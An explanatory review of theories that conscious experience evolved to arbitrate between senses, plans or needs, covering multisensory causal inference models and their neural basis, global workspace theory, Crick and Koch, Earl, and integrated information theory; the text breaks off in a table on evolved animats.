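# Consciousness as an arbiter between the senses: accounts of why experience evolved and what it does

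## What does it mean to ask what experience is for?

Several theories in psychology, neuroscience and philosophy hold that conscious experience evolved as a kind of arbiter, because a brain consists of many partly separate systems and something has to combine their results or resolve their conflicts. The underlying idea is that conscious states join processes that would otherwise run independently. In *The Function of Phenomenal States* (2005), the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella traces this idea back at least to the physiologist Charles Sherrington in 1906.

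Morsella gives the example of someone carrying a painfully hot dish of food to the table. The pain inclines the carrier to let go, but the wish to save the dinner inclines them to hold on. The sensible choice depends on very different kinds of information, such as how badly the hands are burning, what the dish cost and how much work it would take to replace the food. An onlooker sees a single purposeful act, while the carrier feels pulled both ways. Deciding to hold on does not reduce the pain, even though there is something to gain by bearing it. The carrier can control their hands, but a bad enough burn will make them open almost by reflex.

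It is natural to describe experience in such a case as the place where separate systems meet. Part of the carrier's nervous system deals with damage to the skin and part of it with moving objects, yet one person feels the pain and the wish for dinner together, and takes a single action. The arbiter theories treat this description as a biological claim. Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on what "experience", "system" and "for" mean.

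### Experience, access and modules

A creature has experience, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness, if there is something it is like to be that creature, for the creature itself. The philosopher Thomas Nagel (1974) used this now-standard phrase in *What is it like to be a bat?* The burning in the carrier's palms is an example of experience, and so is the look of a red tomato. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block (1995) concedes that nobody can define experience without going in a circle, and that the best one can do is point at cases of seeing, hearing, smelling, tasting and being in pain. By contrast, the carrier's pupils adjust to the light and always match each other in size, which takes some sophisticated control, but the adjustment feels like nothing and happens even in patients in a coma.

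Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, rational control of action and report. Someone carrying a dish who knows that it is hot can say so, infer that the table will need a mat and head for a nearer surface. Block does not require the ability to report, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees and other animals without language have access consciousness.

Experience and access usually come together, so Block uses unusual cases to distinguish them. Suppose a person deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. On Block's reading, the person experienced the noise all along but had access to it only from noon. Block has to invent a case of access without experience, which he bases on blindsight. People with this condition have damage to the primary visual cortex and may say that they see nothing in part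 of the visual field, yet guess correctly, when pressed to choose, whether a line shown there was vertical or horizontal. Block imagines a "superblindsighter" who learns to prompt himself, so that the knowledge that there is a line pops into his head, available for any use, although he sees nothing there.

Real blindsight patients do not do this, and many writers have drawn a conclusion about the function of consciousness from that fact. In a much-repeated example, a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind area. (Block remarks that this takes some poetic licence, since real patients probably could not make out a glass.) The patient is not conscious of the glass and cannot act on it, so these writers conclude that consciousness serves to make information usable. Block objects that the patient lacks both experience and access. Access is by definition availability for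 use, so a patient who loses it also loses the use of the information. Blindsight alone does not show whether losing the experience has any effect. Block leaves open that the missing experience causes the missing access, but he rejects crediting experience with a function that obviously belongs to access.

Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, their introduction to a journal issue on the subject, point out that the distinction between experience and access is conceptual and that the two may be aspects of a single biological phenomenon. If they are, evidence about what access does is also evidence about experience. Otherwise, a theorist who wants to show that experience arbitrates between the senses needs evidence about experience in particular, and most experiments measure something much closer to access. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux (2025)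 makes the general point in the title of his paper, *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is*.

The "separate systems" of the arbiter theories are often modules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) takes the term from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who in 1983 listed nine marks of a module, including speed, automatic operation and a restricted subject matter. The most important is what Fodor called informational encapsulation, which means that a module cannot use information from elsewhere in the mind when it processes its inputs. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. The lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them and is convinced that they are equal. Similarly, the carrier's hand does not hurt less because the carrier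 knows that the dinner is worth a sore hand.

How far the senses are modular in Fodor's sense is disputed. People who see one flash while hearing two beeps report two flashes, so hearing can alter what they see. A defender of modules can sometimes explain such effects by saying that a single module takes in signals from two senses, as speech perception may take in both sounds and lip movements. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no plausible single system of this kind explains the flashes and beeps. The arbiter theories can work with a looser notion, on which a module is a specialised process that works largely on its own inputs and passes on only its result. They still need some separation between these processes, because otherwise there would be nothing to reconcile.

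### What experience contributes

The philosopher David Chalmers named the question of how brain tissue gives rise to any experience the "hard problem". Morsella's "softer problem" is what experience contributes once a creature has it. He thinks the lack of a framework for interpreting data has held back work on the softer problem more than a shortage of data has.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2018), in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, asks much the same question. Once some content has become conscious, "then what happens?" What does its becoming conscious cause, enable or modify? In the case of the dish, this means asking whether the carrier walks faster, shifts grip or fetches a thicker cloth next time because the burn hurt, and which of these things would have happened anyway. Dennett argues that researchers seldom ask this partly because they find it easiest to control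 what reaches the eyes and ears, so they follow signals inwards from the sense organs and tend to regard the job as finished when the signals arrive "in consciousness". They also get clean data by telling people to press one button for a tone and another for a click, which rules out nearly everything else a person could do after consciously hearing the tone.

Dennett expects that answering his question piece by piece will leave no hard problem. Morsella sets the hard problem aside until further discoveries are made. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2025), in *Pondering “consciousness”*, objects that an evolutionary account cannot set it aside, because it has to explain why animals also feel what they detect and react to. This disagreement affects what would count as a complete answer, but researchers can still investigate what experience contributes.

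Dennett's phrase "once some content has become conscious" is ambiguous. It could mean once the creature feels the content, or once the content is available to the rest of the mind. Dennett sees no need to choose, because he denies that experiences have intrinsic qualities beyond what the brain represents and does. Anyone who accepts Block's distinction between the two has to choose, because it may be that nothing that happens after a signal becomes available depends on its being felt.

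### Two senses of "function"

"What is it for?" is an ambiguous question throughout biology, as Fitch and colleagues show with feathers. A flying bird's wing feathers have a curved, asymmetrical shape that helps them generate lift. That is what they do now, and there is good evidence that natural selection shaped them to do it. In an ostrich, whose ancestors flew, what the wing feathers do now differs from what they were once selected to do. They may help to regulate temperature or serve in display, but they do nothing for flight. Some dinosaurs also had feathers before any animal used them to fly. The philosopher Irina Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, mentions the possibility that natural selection first favoured feathers because they helped to control body temperature.

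A part's causal role is what it now contributes to the workings of the whole. Its selected effect is the effect that explains why natural selection favoured it. Some effects are neither, such as the thudding of the heart. Seth (2008), in *Functions of Consciousness*, points out that the heart's pumping helps to explain how oxygen gets round the body, but its thudding does not. Seth also gives an example of a useful causal role that was presumably not selected for, which is the brain's role in enabling people to read.

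The arbiter theories usually claim both that experience settles conflicts and that it evolved because it does. If an experiment proved that pain helps someone carrying a hot dish weigh the burn against losing the dinner, it would establish a causal role for experience, but not why experience evolved. Experience might have spread among animals for some other reason and acquired this role later, as feathers were later used for flight, or it might have been a by-product of something else that was useful. Mikhalevich therefore thinks researchers should ask how consciousness evolved before they ask what adaptive function it has. In practice, many assume a function and explore what follows from it. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (2025) openly adopts this assumption as a working hypothesis, on the ground that it yields predictions and comparisons between species.

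### Three versions of the arbiter idea

What experience arbitrates between differs from theory to theory. It may be sensory signals, plans for action, or needs.

Conflicts between sensory signals are about what is out there. At a ventriloquist's show, the sound comes from the performer, but the puppet's mouth moves and the audience hears the voice come from the puppet. There is a fact about where the sound came from, and a good way of settling such conflicts usually gets that fact right, even if it fails in this case. On this version of the idea, experience brings the evidence of the different senses into a single picture of the world.

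Plans can conflict even when perception is working perfectly. A person carrying a hot dish may have no doubt about where it is or how hot it is, yet be inclined both to drop it and to hold it, which the same pair of hands cannot do at once. In theories that focus on this kind of conflict, such as Morsella's, experience lets the rival inclinations jointly influence what the body does.

Competing needs raise a different difficulty. Fitch and colleagues describe an animal that is thirsty, hungry and threatened by a predator all at once. It can't learn from the outside world how much thirst is worth how much danger, so it needs a common scale to compare them. Brown and Birch, both writing in the same journal issue, follow the physiologist Michel Cabanac in suggesting that pleasantness and unpleasantness provide that scale, as a common currency for different needs.

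The hot dish example involves both a conflict of plans and a conflict of needs, but the two can occur separately. A carrier who hesitates between the nearest worktop and the table has two plans for meeting the same need, to end the burning. An animal at rest may be both hungry and thirsty before it has begun to do anything about either. Morsella observes that the ventriloquist's audience notices only the result and no conflict, whereas the carrier is painfully aware of both inclinations. A finding that people combine sights and sounds without experiencing the process would therefore count heavily against the sensory version but might not affect the others. Similarly, proof that animals trade food against pain on a felt scale would not support the claim that experience unites the senses.

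### What each version has to show

A theorist who argues that experience settles conflicts of any kind has to show that those conflicts need settling, that experience settles them, and that nothing without experience would have done the job.

Conflicts can end without an arbiter, so a theorist can't assume that one is needed. If two impulses act on the same muscles and the stronger prevails, nothing else has to weigh them. The same is true of two senses that feed into one system from the start. The theorist has to find cases where separate processes give conflicting results and where direct competition between them would leave the animal worse off than some way of taking both into account.

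Showing that experience settles conflicts between the senses takes more than showing that it is present when they are settled. Block discusses a diagram by the psychologist Daniel Schacter in which a box labelled "phenomenal consciousness" collects results from specialised modules and sends them to an executive system that controls reasoning and action. Block distinguishes three things the box might mean. Experience may merely accompany this collecting and sending, it may be identical to the process, or it may be something distinct that helps to carry the process out. Schacter's diagram expresses the third, which is also what most people would understand by an arbiter. Evidence that experience and integration occur together fits all three. It also fits the possibility that experience comes after the conflict is settled, as seems to happen at the ventriloquist's show, where the voice already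 has a location when the audience experiences it.

Taken strictly, the claim that nothing but experience would have served means that no possible mechanism could do the job without it, and hardly anyone has an argument for that. Morsella explicitly makes the weaker claim that other mechanisms might in principle achieve what conscious states achieve, but that natural selection happened to favour conscious states in the course of human evolution. Block illustrates the weaker claim with a computer that runs on water. The water does real work, and the machine stops without it, even if an electrical computer could perform the same calculations without water. Seth makes the same point in general terms, arguing that even if a creature could do something without consciousness, consciousness may still have an effect when the creature does it consciously.

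The weaker claim still needs support. In *The function(s) of consciousness revisited*, the biologist Thurston Lacalli (2026) argues that for any function assigned to consciousness, an unconscious mechanism might produce the same behaviour using the same amount of energy. If so, natural selection would not have favoured the conscious mechanism, and an account of why experience evolved has to say what advantage it had over unconscious alternatives. The advantage could be small or intermittent. Fitch and colleagues think it is enough for conscious processing to work better on average, and in the long run, than unconscious processing of the same type. Even this is hard to test, because the ideal test would compare creatures that differ only in whether they settle a conflict with or without experience. Such creatures are seldom available because, as with the blindsight patients, whatever removes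 the experience of a signal usually removes access to it as well.

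## How does the brain settle disagreements between the senses?

Researchers can describe conflicts between sensory signals more exactly than conflicts between plans or needs, because they can choose how far apart two signals are and measure what people perceive. This work has produced a mathematical account that predicts people's answers well in many cases. The account grew partly out of the study of illusions such as the ventriloquist illusion.

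### What people notice when signals conflict

*Direct eye gaze enhances the ventriloquism effect* (2022) points out that a flash of light and a burst of noise are enough to produce the ventriloquist effect. People asked to locate the noise place it too near the flash, even when told to ignore the light. In *Broad generalisation of the ventriloquism aftereffect across sound frequencies* (2026), the average shift was about 6.3°. The listener notices only the result, a sound in a definite place. The effect can occur even when the listener doesn't see the flash, according to Delong, Aller and colleagues (2018) in *Invisible Flashes Alter Perceived Sound Location*.

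The McGurk effect changes what people hear rather than where they hear it. *Semantic and spatial congruency mould audiovisual integration depending on perceptual awareness* (Delong and Noppeney, 2021) gives the usual example, in which the sound is "ba", the lips on the screen form "ga", and the viewer hears "da". The viewer hears this as one ordinary syllable and doesn't notice any merging.

Binocular rivalry is a conflict within vision. If one eye is shown a face and the other a house, people usually see the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again, rather than a steady blend of the two. Unlike the ventriloquist's audience, they notice that something is happening, because the picture keeps changing. But at any moment they are largely unaware of the other picture, and they are not aware at all of what makes the two switch. Delong and colleagues used a related method to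 hide their flashes, showing a faint flash to one eye and rapidly changing patterns to the other.

Rivalry shows that the brain does not always settle a conflict by compromise. The mathematical account applies to cases like ventriloquism, where the two signals are estimates of the same quantity and an intermediate answer makes sense.

### Weighting the senses by reliability

The idea that people rely more on whichever sense is more precise at the time explains the ventriloquist effect better than the idea that vision always outranks hearing.

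Suppose that sight and hearing each provide an estimate of where something is, and that each estimate contains some random error. The variance of an estimate is the average of its squared errors, so a reliable sense has a low variance. Let S be the variance for sight and H the variance for hearing. If the two errors are independent, the weighted average with the smallest possible variance gives each sense a weight proportional to 1 divided by its variance:

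weight of sight = (1/S) / (1/S + 1/H)

weight of hearing = (1/H) / (1/S + 1/H)

variance of the combined estimate = (S × H) / (S + H)

If sight is typically out by 2° and hearing by 4°, the variances are 4 and 16. Sight then gets a weight of 0.8 and hearing 0.2. The combined variance is 3.2, so the typical error is about 1.8°. That is only slightly better than sight alone, but the combined estimate is always more precise than either estimate alone.

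The rule therefore predicts both where the compromise falls and how precise it is. Ghosh and Butler (2026), in *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*, credit Ernst and Banks with demonstrating in 2002 that adults combine their senses in this way. Four people judged the height of a simulated ridge about 5.5 cm tall, which they could see in a mirror and feel between finger and thumb. They first judged it by sight alone and by touch alone, which gave the variance of each sense. They then used both senses, while the apparatus made the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm. When the image was clear, their judgements stayed close to the height they saw. As the experimenters added visual noise, the judgements moved towards the height they felt, by roughly the amount the rule predicts. Using both senses also improved precision about as much as predicted. When questioned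 afterwards, none of the four had noticed that the two heights ever differed.

Alais and Burr (2004), in *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, applied the same test to ventriloquism. Observers saw blurred blobs of light and heard clicks, and judged which of two successive events was further to the left. In one of the events, the light and the click came from different places. When the blob was 4° wide, people located that event near the light. When the blob was 64° wide, which made it very hard to place, they located the event near the click. With blobs of about 32°, they located it near the average of the two positions. The predictions were based only on how well each person had located lights and clicks separately, with nothing adjusted to fit the combined results.

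The gain in precision was harder to measure, because under the rule errors should shrink by a factor of about 1.41 at most. Averaged over six observers, the factor was 1.43, but for most individual observers the improvement over their better sense was not statistically significant. The extreme blurring was necessary partly because the clicks were unusually hard to locate. The observers could use only the difference in arrival time between the two ears, and they located the clicks about six times less accurately than people normally locate sounds. Alais and Burr estimate that a blur of about 10° would probably be enough under natural conditions. That is still a gross distortion of vision, which helps to explain why people rarely notice the reverse effect.

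### Working out whether two signals belong together

Alais and Burr asked their observers to think of each light and click as one event, like a ball hitting the screen. The weighting rule applies only if both signals come from one event. If someone watching a bird hears a dog bark off to one side, averaging the two positions would wrongly place the bark nearer the bird. So before combining two signals, the brain has to work out whether they came from the same source, a process called causal inference. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007) built the standard model of it in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*.

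In the model, sight registers a light at position s and hearing registers a sound at position h, both measured in degrees from straight ahead. Both senses are noisy, so neither position is exactly right. The two hypotheses are that one source produced both signals or that two unrelated sources did. The model's prior expectation about where things tend to be is a bell curve centred straight ahead with variance P.

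The next step is to calculate how probable the registered positions would be under each hypothesis. If there is one source, the light and the sound started from the same place, so only sensory noise can have separated them. The likelihood of the two positions is then

L1 = exp(−[P(s − h)² + H·s² + S·h²] / (2D)) / (2π√D), where D = S·H + S·P + H·P

The important term is P(s − h)², which makes this likelihood fall steeply as the two positions move apart. If there are two sources, the positions have nothing to do with each other, and the likelihood is the product of two separate bell curves:

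L2 = exp(−s² / (2(S + P)) − h² / (2(H + P))) / (2π√((S + P)(H + P)))

Bayes' rule combines these likelihoods with the probability c that lights and sounds share a source in general. The probability that this particular light and sound share one is

q = c·L1 / (c·L1 + (1 − c)·L2)

The model then works out the best estimate of the sound's position under each hypothesis. With one source, it is the reliability-weighted average from before, with the prior expectation included as a third contributor. With two sources, the light is irrelevant, and only the sound and the prior expectation count:

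one source: (s/S + h/H) / (1/S + 1/H + 1/P)

two sources: (h/H) / (1/H + 1/P)

The final estimate is q times the one-source estimate plus (1 − q) times the two-source estimate. This average gives the smallest expected squared error without requiring a choice between the two hypotheses.

Suppose sight registers a light straight ahead, at 0°. The noise is 2° for sight and 4° for hearing, the prior expectation has a spread of 10°, and the prior odds of a common source are even. The variances S, H and P are therefore 4, 16 and 100. If hearing registers the sound at 5°, L1 is about 0.00187 and L2 about 0.00130, so the probability of a common source is 0.59. The table gives the results for this sound and three others.

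| Sound registered at | Probability of one source | Estimate if one source | Estimate if two sources | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.71 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5° | 0.59 | 0.97° | 4.31° | 2.34° |
| 10° | 0.23 | 1.94° | 8.62° | 7.08° |
| 20° | below 0.001 | 3.88° | 17.24° | 17.23° |

In the model, even a light and a sound that coincide exactly might have separate sources, because unrelated things are sometimes in the same place. When hearing registers the sound at 5°, the light shifts the final estimate by about 2° from where it would be with two sources. At 10° the shift is about 1.5°, and at 20° it is almost zero. If the brain always combined the signals, the shift would keep growing with the distance between them, to more than 13° in the last row. A listener who hears the 5° sound at 2.3° hears it at a compromise between the two hypotheses, which is not the best guess under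 either.

Körding and colleagues tested the model on nineteen students, who saw brief lights and heard bursts of noise at five positions and reported where each had been. With four adjustable parameters, the model accounted for 97% of the variance in the pooled responses. Models that always or never combined the signals fitted much worse.

They also compared the model with an earlier experiment in which people said on each trial whether the light and the sound had a common cause. The model explained 72% of the variance in those judgements. It also explained why people who judged that there were two sources placed the sound further from the light than it really was. In the model, this happens because hearing is noisy. When the noise makes the sound seem close to the light, people tend to judge that there was one source, so the trials on which they report two are mostly those where the noise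 made the sound seem further away.

These reports suggest that people are partly aware of how the brain settles such conflicts. People can often say whether a sight and a sound seemed to belong together, which is one of the things the model calculates, but they do not report weighing variances or comparing likelihoods.

The standard model makes simplifying assumptions, including that each sense is equally noisy in all directions and that expectations follow a simple bell curve. Liu, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference*, collected about 3,000 responses from each of fifteen people and found that other assumptions fitted better. Noise was lowest straight ahead, rose towards the sides and then levelled off, while the prior expectation had a sharper central peak. People may also misjudge how reliable their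 senses are. *Humans use underestimates of auditory spatial and temporal uncertainty for perceptual inference* (2025) reports that they treat their hearing as more precise than it is, which would lead them to give sounds more weight than the ideal calculation does. Findings like these count against the claim that perception is strictly optimal, but they don't change the model's basic sequence of steps.

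### Where in the brain this happens

Scientists first found neurons that combine the senses in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps turn the eyes towards things. According to *Multisensory integration in the mammalian brain* (2023), the pioneering recordings came from anaesthetised cats. Neurons in the deeper layers responded more strongly or more weakly to a light and a sound together than to either alone, depending largely on whether the two coincided in space and time. The boost was greatest when each signal alone had a weak effect, which is when an animal has most to gain from combining them.

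Cats need experience to develop this ability fully. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experience Creates the Multisensory Transform in the Superior Colliculus* that if a cat grows up without experiencing sights and sounds together, these neurons respond no more strongly to the pair than to one signal alone.

A fairly simple circuit can produce much of this behaviour. Ghosh and Butler describe a model by Ohshiro and colleagues in which each neuron adds up its inputs from the different senses, and its response is then divided by the combined activity of the whole population. The model reproduces the extra boost for weak signals and the way signals from different places suppress each other, without any neuron that compares the senses and chooses between them.

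In humans, the best-known evidence about causal inference comes from the cerebral cortex. Rohe and Noppeney (2015), in *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, scanned five people for about eighteen hours each while they located noises or clouds of dots. They fitted the causal inference model to each person's answers to get the estimates it would produce at each stage, then trained a program to recover those estimates from patterns of brain activity. In the early visual and auditory areas, the program was best at recovering the separate estimates for sight and sound. Further along, in the back part of the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe, it was best at recovering the estimate that assumes one source. It was best at recovering the final average only in the front part of the same groove.

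Different regions of the cortex seem to represent the model's different estimates, but the division is not clean. The estimates resemble one another, so most regions carried some information about several of them, and no region carried only one. The sample was also very small. But later work with other methods supports the general picture. Rohe, Ehlis and Noppeney (2019), in *The neural dynamics of hierarchical Bayesian causal inference in multisensory perception*, recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people counted flashes and beeps. The brain first represented the two numbers independently, and their weighted average appeared later.

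Recordings from single neurons also point to the frontal lobe. Qi, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Neural dynamics of causal inference in the macaque frontoparietal circuit*, trained three monkeys to reach for a target with a hidden arm while watching a virtual arm that was sometimes rotated away from the real one. Small mismatches shifted the monkeys' sense of where their arm was, but beyond about 20° the shift stopped growing or shrank, as causal inference predicts. Neurons in the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, tracked the probability that the seen arm and the felt arm were the same. Neurons in the parietal cortex also carried this information and adjusted their representation of the arm to match.

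The outcome of a conflict can also show up in brain areas that mainly serve one sense. *Closing the loop on multisensory interactions* (Tong, Parisi and colleagues, 2018) reviews studies in which a light shifted where people heard a sound to the left or right. About 260 milliseconds after the sound, brain activity was stronger on the side opposite to where the person heard it, and scans showed a similar difference in the auditory cortex. After repeated mismatches, people go on mislocating sounds in the direction of the earlier lights even when there is no light. This aftereffect can follow a single mismatch, and it fades within tens of seconds. The brain therefore settles each disagreement as it comes, but also partly recalibrates hearing.

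It is still unclear how neurons carry out the calculation. Liu, Huang and Zeng (2026), in *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, distinguish two possibilities. Some neurons may explicitly represent the probability of a common source, and this may control how far the signals combine. Alternatively, the right behaviour may emerge from interactions across a whole network in which nothing represents that probability. The recordings from monkeys favour the first, but few experiments have interfered with the relevant neurons to see what changes.

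Either way, the calculation can be described without mentioning experience. It uses registered positions, variances and probabilities, and Tong and colleagues built a network of simulated neurons that approximates its average results. This leaves open whether experience plays any part when a living brain does the same calculation.

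## Does experience exist to bring separate processes together?

Even if the brain settles disagreements between sight and hearing without experience, the result still has to reach the systems that use it. Someone who hears a voice come from a puppet can point at the puppet, laugh, tell a friend about it and remember it the next day. All of these depend on the same answer about where the voice came from. Many theorists think experience matters here because it brings together processes that would otherwise work separately.

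Morsella uses the term "integration consensus" for the view that experience serves to bring separate processes together. He traces it to Sherrington, who explained the nervous system as an orderly interaction between sense organs, muscles and the nerve cells linking them, but doubted that anyone could ever explain experience mechanically. The idea resurfaced in several fields late in the twentieth century. Bernard Baars gave it its best-known psychological form in 1988, and the neuroscientists Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi developed versions based on patterns of brain activity. According to Seth, most people who hold the view think consciousness is useful mainly because it makes behaviour flexible and sensitive to context. They disagree about how much of that flexibility and sensitivity experience itself produces.

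### The global workspace

In Baars's global workspace theory, many specialised processes run at the same time. Each has a narrow task, such as recognising faces or keeping balance, and cannot use most of what the others produce. The processes are fast but fairly inflexible. They share a single workspace that can hold very little at once. Whatever enters the workspace becomes available to all of them, and according to Baars this availability makes it conscious. The workspace is usually compared to a theatre, where many people work behind the scenes but the audience sees only what happens on stage.

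The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues later worked out how a brain might do this. When a picture appears, activity spreads from the eyes through the visual areas, where specialised groups of neurons respond to edges, colours and faces. Much of this happens even if the person never consciously sees the picture. Many signals compete, and attention favours some over others. Signals that stay below a certain threshold fade. If one passes it, neurons with long connections, especially in the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain, excite one another and the visual neurons that started the process. The activity then sustains itself, suppresses competing signals and spreads across much of the brain. Dehaene's group calls this sudden amplification "ignition".

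Pain from a hot dish can make the hands open even if the workspace doesn't broadcast it. But once the pain is broadcast, memory can supply the price of the dish, spatial systems can locate the nearest worktop, and language can produce a shout for help. None of these systems needs its own connection to the skin. Baars thinks broadcasting matters most in new situations, because specialized systems already have responses to familiar ones.

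Seth describes two further advantages that theorists have claimed for broadcasting. Shanahan and Baars argue that it helps the brain find relevant knowledge without checking everything it knows. If every specialist receives the same content, they can all search for something related to it at the same time. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a workspace lets an animal try out actions internally before performing them, which uses less energy and is less dangerous than trying them in the world.

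In this theory, competition between signals decides what enters the workspace, and the broadcast then spreads the result, so experience is not quite an arbiter. Repeated broadcasts could still help to settle a conflict. For example, the pain might bring to mind the price of the dish, and that thought might then displace the pain. But the competition and the specialists would do the weighing, and experience would consist of the winning signal being widely available.

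*Insights into conscious cognitive information processing* (2024) objects that Baars's account makes consciousness too passive, because nothing operates on the information while it is in the workspace. It adds that such a small store seems badly suited to complex problems. Baars can reply that the specialist processes operate on the information, and that a large problem can pass through the workspace in pieces.

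Seth raises the more serious difficulty that researchers have built computer models with a global workspace, yet few people would call those models conscious. If the models do what the theory requires, broadcasting can happen without experience. Seth also points out that being in the workspace amounts to what Block calls access consciousness. Unless access and experience are the same thing, the theory explains how information becomes available but not what an organism gains by experiencing it.

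### Information for the systems that plan

The biologist Francis Crick and the neuroscientist Christof Koch proposed, more specifically, that consciousness makes a single interpretation of a scene available to the parts of the brain that choose between plans for action. Koch calls this interpretation an "executive summary". *A framework for consciousness* (Crick and Koch, 2003) describes a sensory cortex full of highly specific detectors for such things as orientation, motion and faces. What reaches the eyes is ambiguous, so the brain has to use past experience to interpret it.

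The brain could instead connect the detectors directly to the muscles, and many of its routines already work more or less like this. Someone reaching for a glass, for example, doesn't have to think about how wide to open their hand. But a separate routine for every combination of object, situation and goal would be a clumsy way to deal with a varied world. A single summary gives all the planning systems the same description, so they don't each have to reconcile the detectors' conflicting results.

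Binocular rivalry fits this proposal fairly well, because the viewer has only one usable interpretation at a time. However, the brain has to choose between the face and the house before it can send the planning systems a summary, and people don't experience that choice being made. Under this proposal, then, experience plays a role in conflicts between plans because it is the information that planning uses, but it doesn't settle conflicts between sensory signals.

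Earl (2014), in *The biological function of consciousness*, goes further and argues that consciousness does no processing at all. Earl describes being absorbed in an article, hearing a noise and wondering whether to go on reading or make coffee. Earl feels tension between the two impulses, then gets up and makes coffee without ever experiencing the deciding. Similarly, people who add two numbers or search for a name become aware of the answer but not of the process that produced it.

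Earl supports these observations with experiments. In one, Hansen and Skavensky used a hammer to hit a point of light that appeared briefly somewhere along a line. When the light came on during a rapid eye movement, they were not aware of seeing it, but their blows were as fast and accurate as when they were aware of it. In other experiments, when a target moved as people reached for it, they corrected their reach within about 100 to 120 milliseconds. Earl cites estimates that people take 150 to 300 milliseconds to experience such a change, so the experience comes too late to guide the correction.

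Earl argues that consciousness must have a function, because it is too complex to have evolved without one and represents the world too faithfully. If it is useful but does no processing, it must be information processed by something else, which Earl calls the flexible response mechanism. This mechanism takes over when automatic responses are inadequate, and it needs a limited selection of relevant information, held long enough to work on. Conscious experience meets these needs because it leaves out most of what is going on and can last while a person thinks. It can represent a remembered or imagined situation as well as the present one.

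Earl's best evidence comes from cases where information is missing from consciousness. Persaud and Cowey asked a man with blindsight to say "up" when a stimulus was in the lower part of his visual field and "down" when it was in the upper part. He could do this where he could see, but in his blind area he named the stimulus's actual position more often than chance. Information about the position had clearly reached the systems that control speech, but he couldn't apply the instruction to reverse it. Absent-mindedness is similar. A person who means to depart from a familiar route but starts thinking about something else may follow the usual route.

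This is good evidence that some information can drive a habitual response without being available for a flexible one. It is weaker evidence that feeling makes the difference, because the blindsight patient lacks access to the stimulus as well as experience of it. Earl replies that consciousness cannot be separated from the brain structure that has it, so evidence that one is useful is evidence that both are. That may be true, but it assumes an answer to the question of what the feeling adds. The introspective argument is also incomplete, because Earl concedes that nobody knows what experiencing a mental process would be like, and people might therefore have trouble recognising one if they did.

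If Earl is right, the arbiter is the flexible response mechanism, which works unconsciously, and experience supplies the evidence for the decision. The pain in the carrier's hands and the wish to save the dinner would both be inputs, and the carrier would learn the result by noticing that their hands were still holding on.

### Experience as integration

Koch later became a leading supporter of Tononi's integrated information theory, which belongs to the integration consensus. The workspace theory describes something that conscious information does, whereas Tononi's theory identifies experience with a certain kind of integration without attributing a function to it.

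Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, start from features they think every experience has, including unity. A person who sees the word "honeymoon" has one experience of the whole word, which is more than an experience of "honey" on the left plus one of "moon" on the right. Tononi and Koch infer that the physical basis of an experience must also be a whole that cannot be reduced to independent parts.

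The theory measures this with a quantity called Φ ("phi"). Very roughly, one first works out how the present state of a system, and of each part and combination of parts, limits what the system could have been doing a moment ago and could do next. One then divides the system in two and replaces the signals crossing the division in one direction with random noise. Φ is how much this changes those limits, using the division that changes them least.

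Suppose two switches, A and B, each copy the state the other had a moment before. If A is on now, B must have been on a moment ago and will be on a moment from now. Replacing the signals from A to B with noise destroys part of this connection, so Φ is greater than zero. If each switch instead repeats its own last state, cutting the pair apart changes nothing, and Φ is zero. Φ is also zero in any network whose signals all flow forwards, however complicated, because there is always a way to cut the network in two so that signals cross the cut in only one direction, and noise in the other direction makes no difference.

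Tononi and Koch hold that an experience is identical to the structure of causes and effects in a system where Φ is at a maximum. They state that the theory "takes no position on the function of experience as such" and compare experience to mass and electric charge, which physicists do not explain by saying what they are for. Their view matches one of the possibilities Block distinguished in Schacter's diagram, that experience is identical to the integrating process and is not a further thing that helps it.

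Some evidence suggests that integration and consciousness go together. When researchers stimulate the cortex of an awake person with a magnetic pulse from outside the skull, the recorded activity is widespread and varied. In deep sleep or under a general anaesthetic, it either stays local or spreads uniformly. The theory also offers an explanation for why people can lose most of the cerebellum, which contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, without any apparent loss of consciousness. The cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently.

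Such findings make it plausible that a conscious brain must be integrated, but they do not show what experience contributes. Seth reports the criticism that theories of this kind define the problem away, and notes that it may be possible to construct unconscious systems with arbitrarily high Φ. Tononi and Koch would deny that such systems were unconscious, but their reason would be the theory itself.

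### Evolving integrated brains

Tononi and Koch think the theory can still explain why consciousness evolved. If experience is integration, anything that favoured integrated brains also favoured experience. They point to computer simulations of "animats", simple creatures whose small networks evolve by mutation and selection.

In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) had their animats play a game resembling Tetris. Blocks drifted sideways as they fell, and the animat had to move left or right to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others. It had two sensors, two motors and up to four elements in between. The sensors registered only whether a block was directly overhead at that moment, so the animat needed some memory to work out which way the block was moving. Each run began with 100 animats whose elements were not connected. The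 program tested them on 128 falling blocks, copied the more successful ones more often, introduced random mutations and repeated the process for 60,000 generations.

The researchers ran four versions of the game fifty times each. In the first, an animat could recognise a large block because the block covered both sensors at once. In the fourth, the animat had to combine information from at least three moments to tell the sizes apart.

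| Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Average final success | Runs that reached a perfect score | Average correlation of Φ with success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 94% | 13 | 0.11 |
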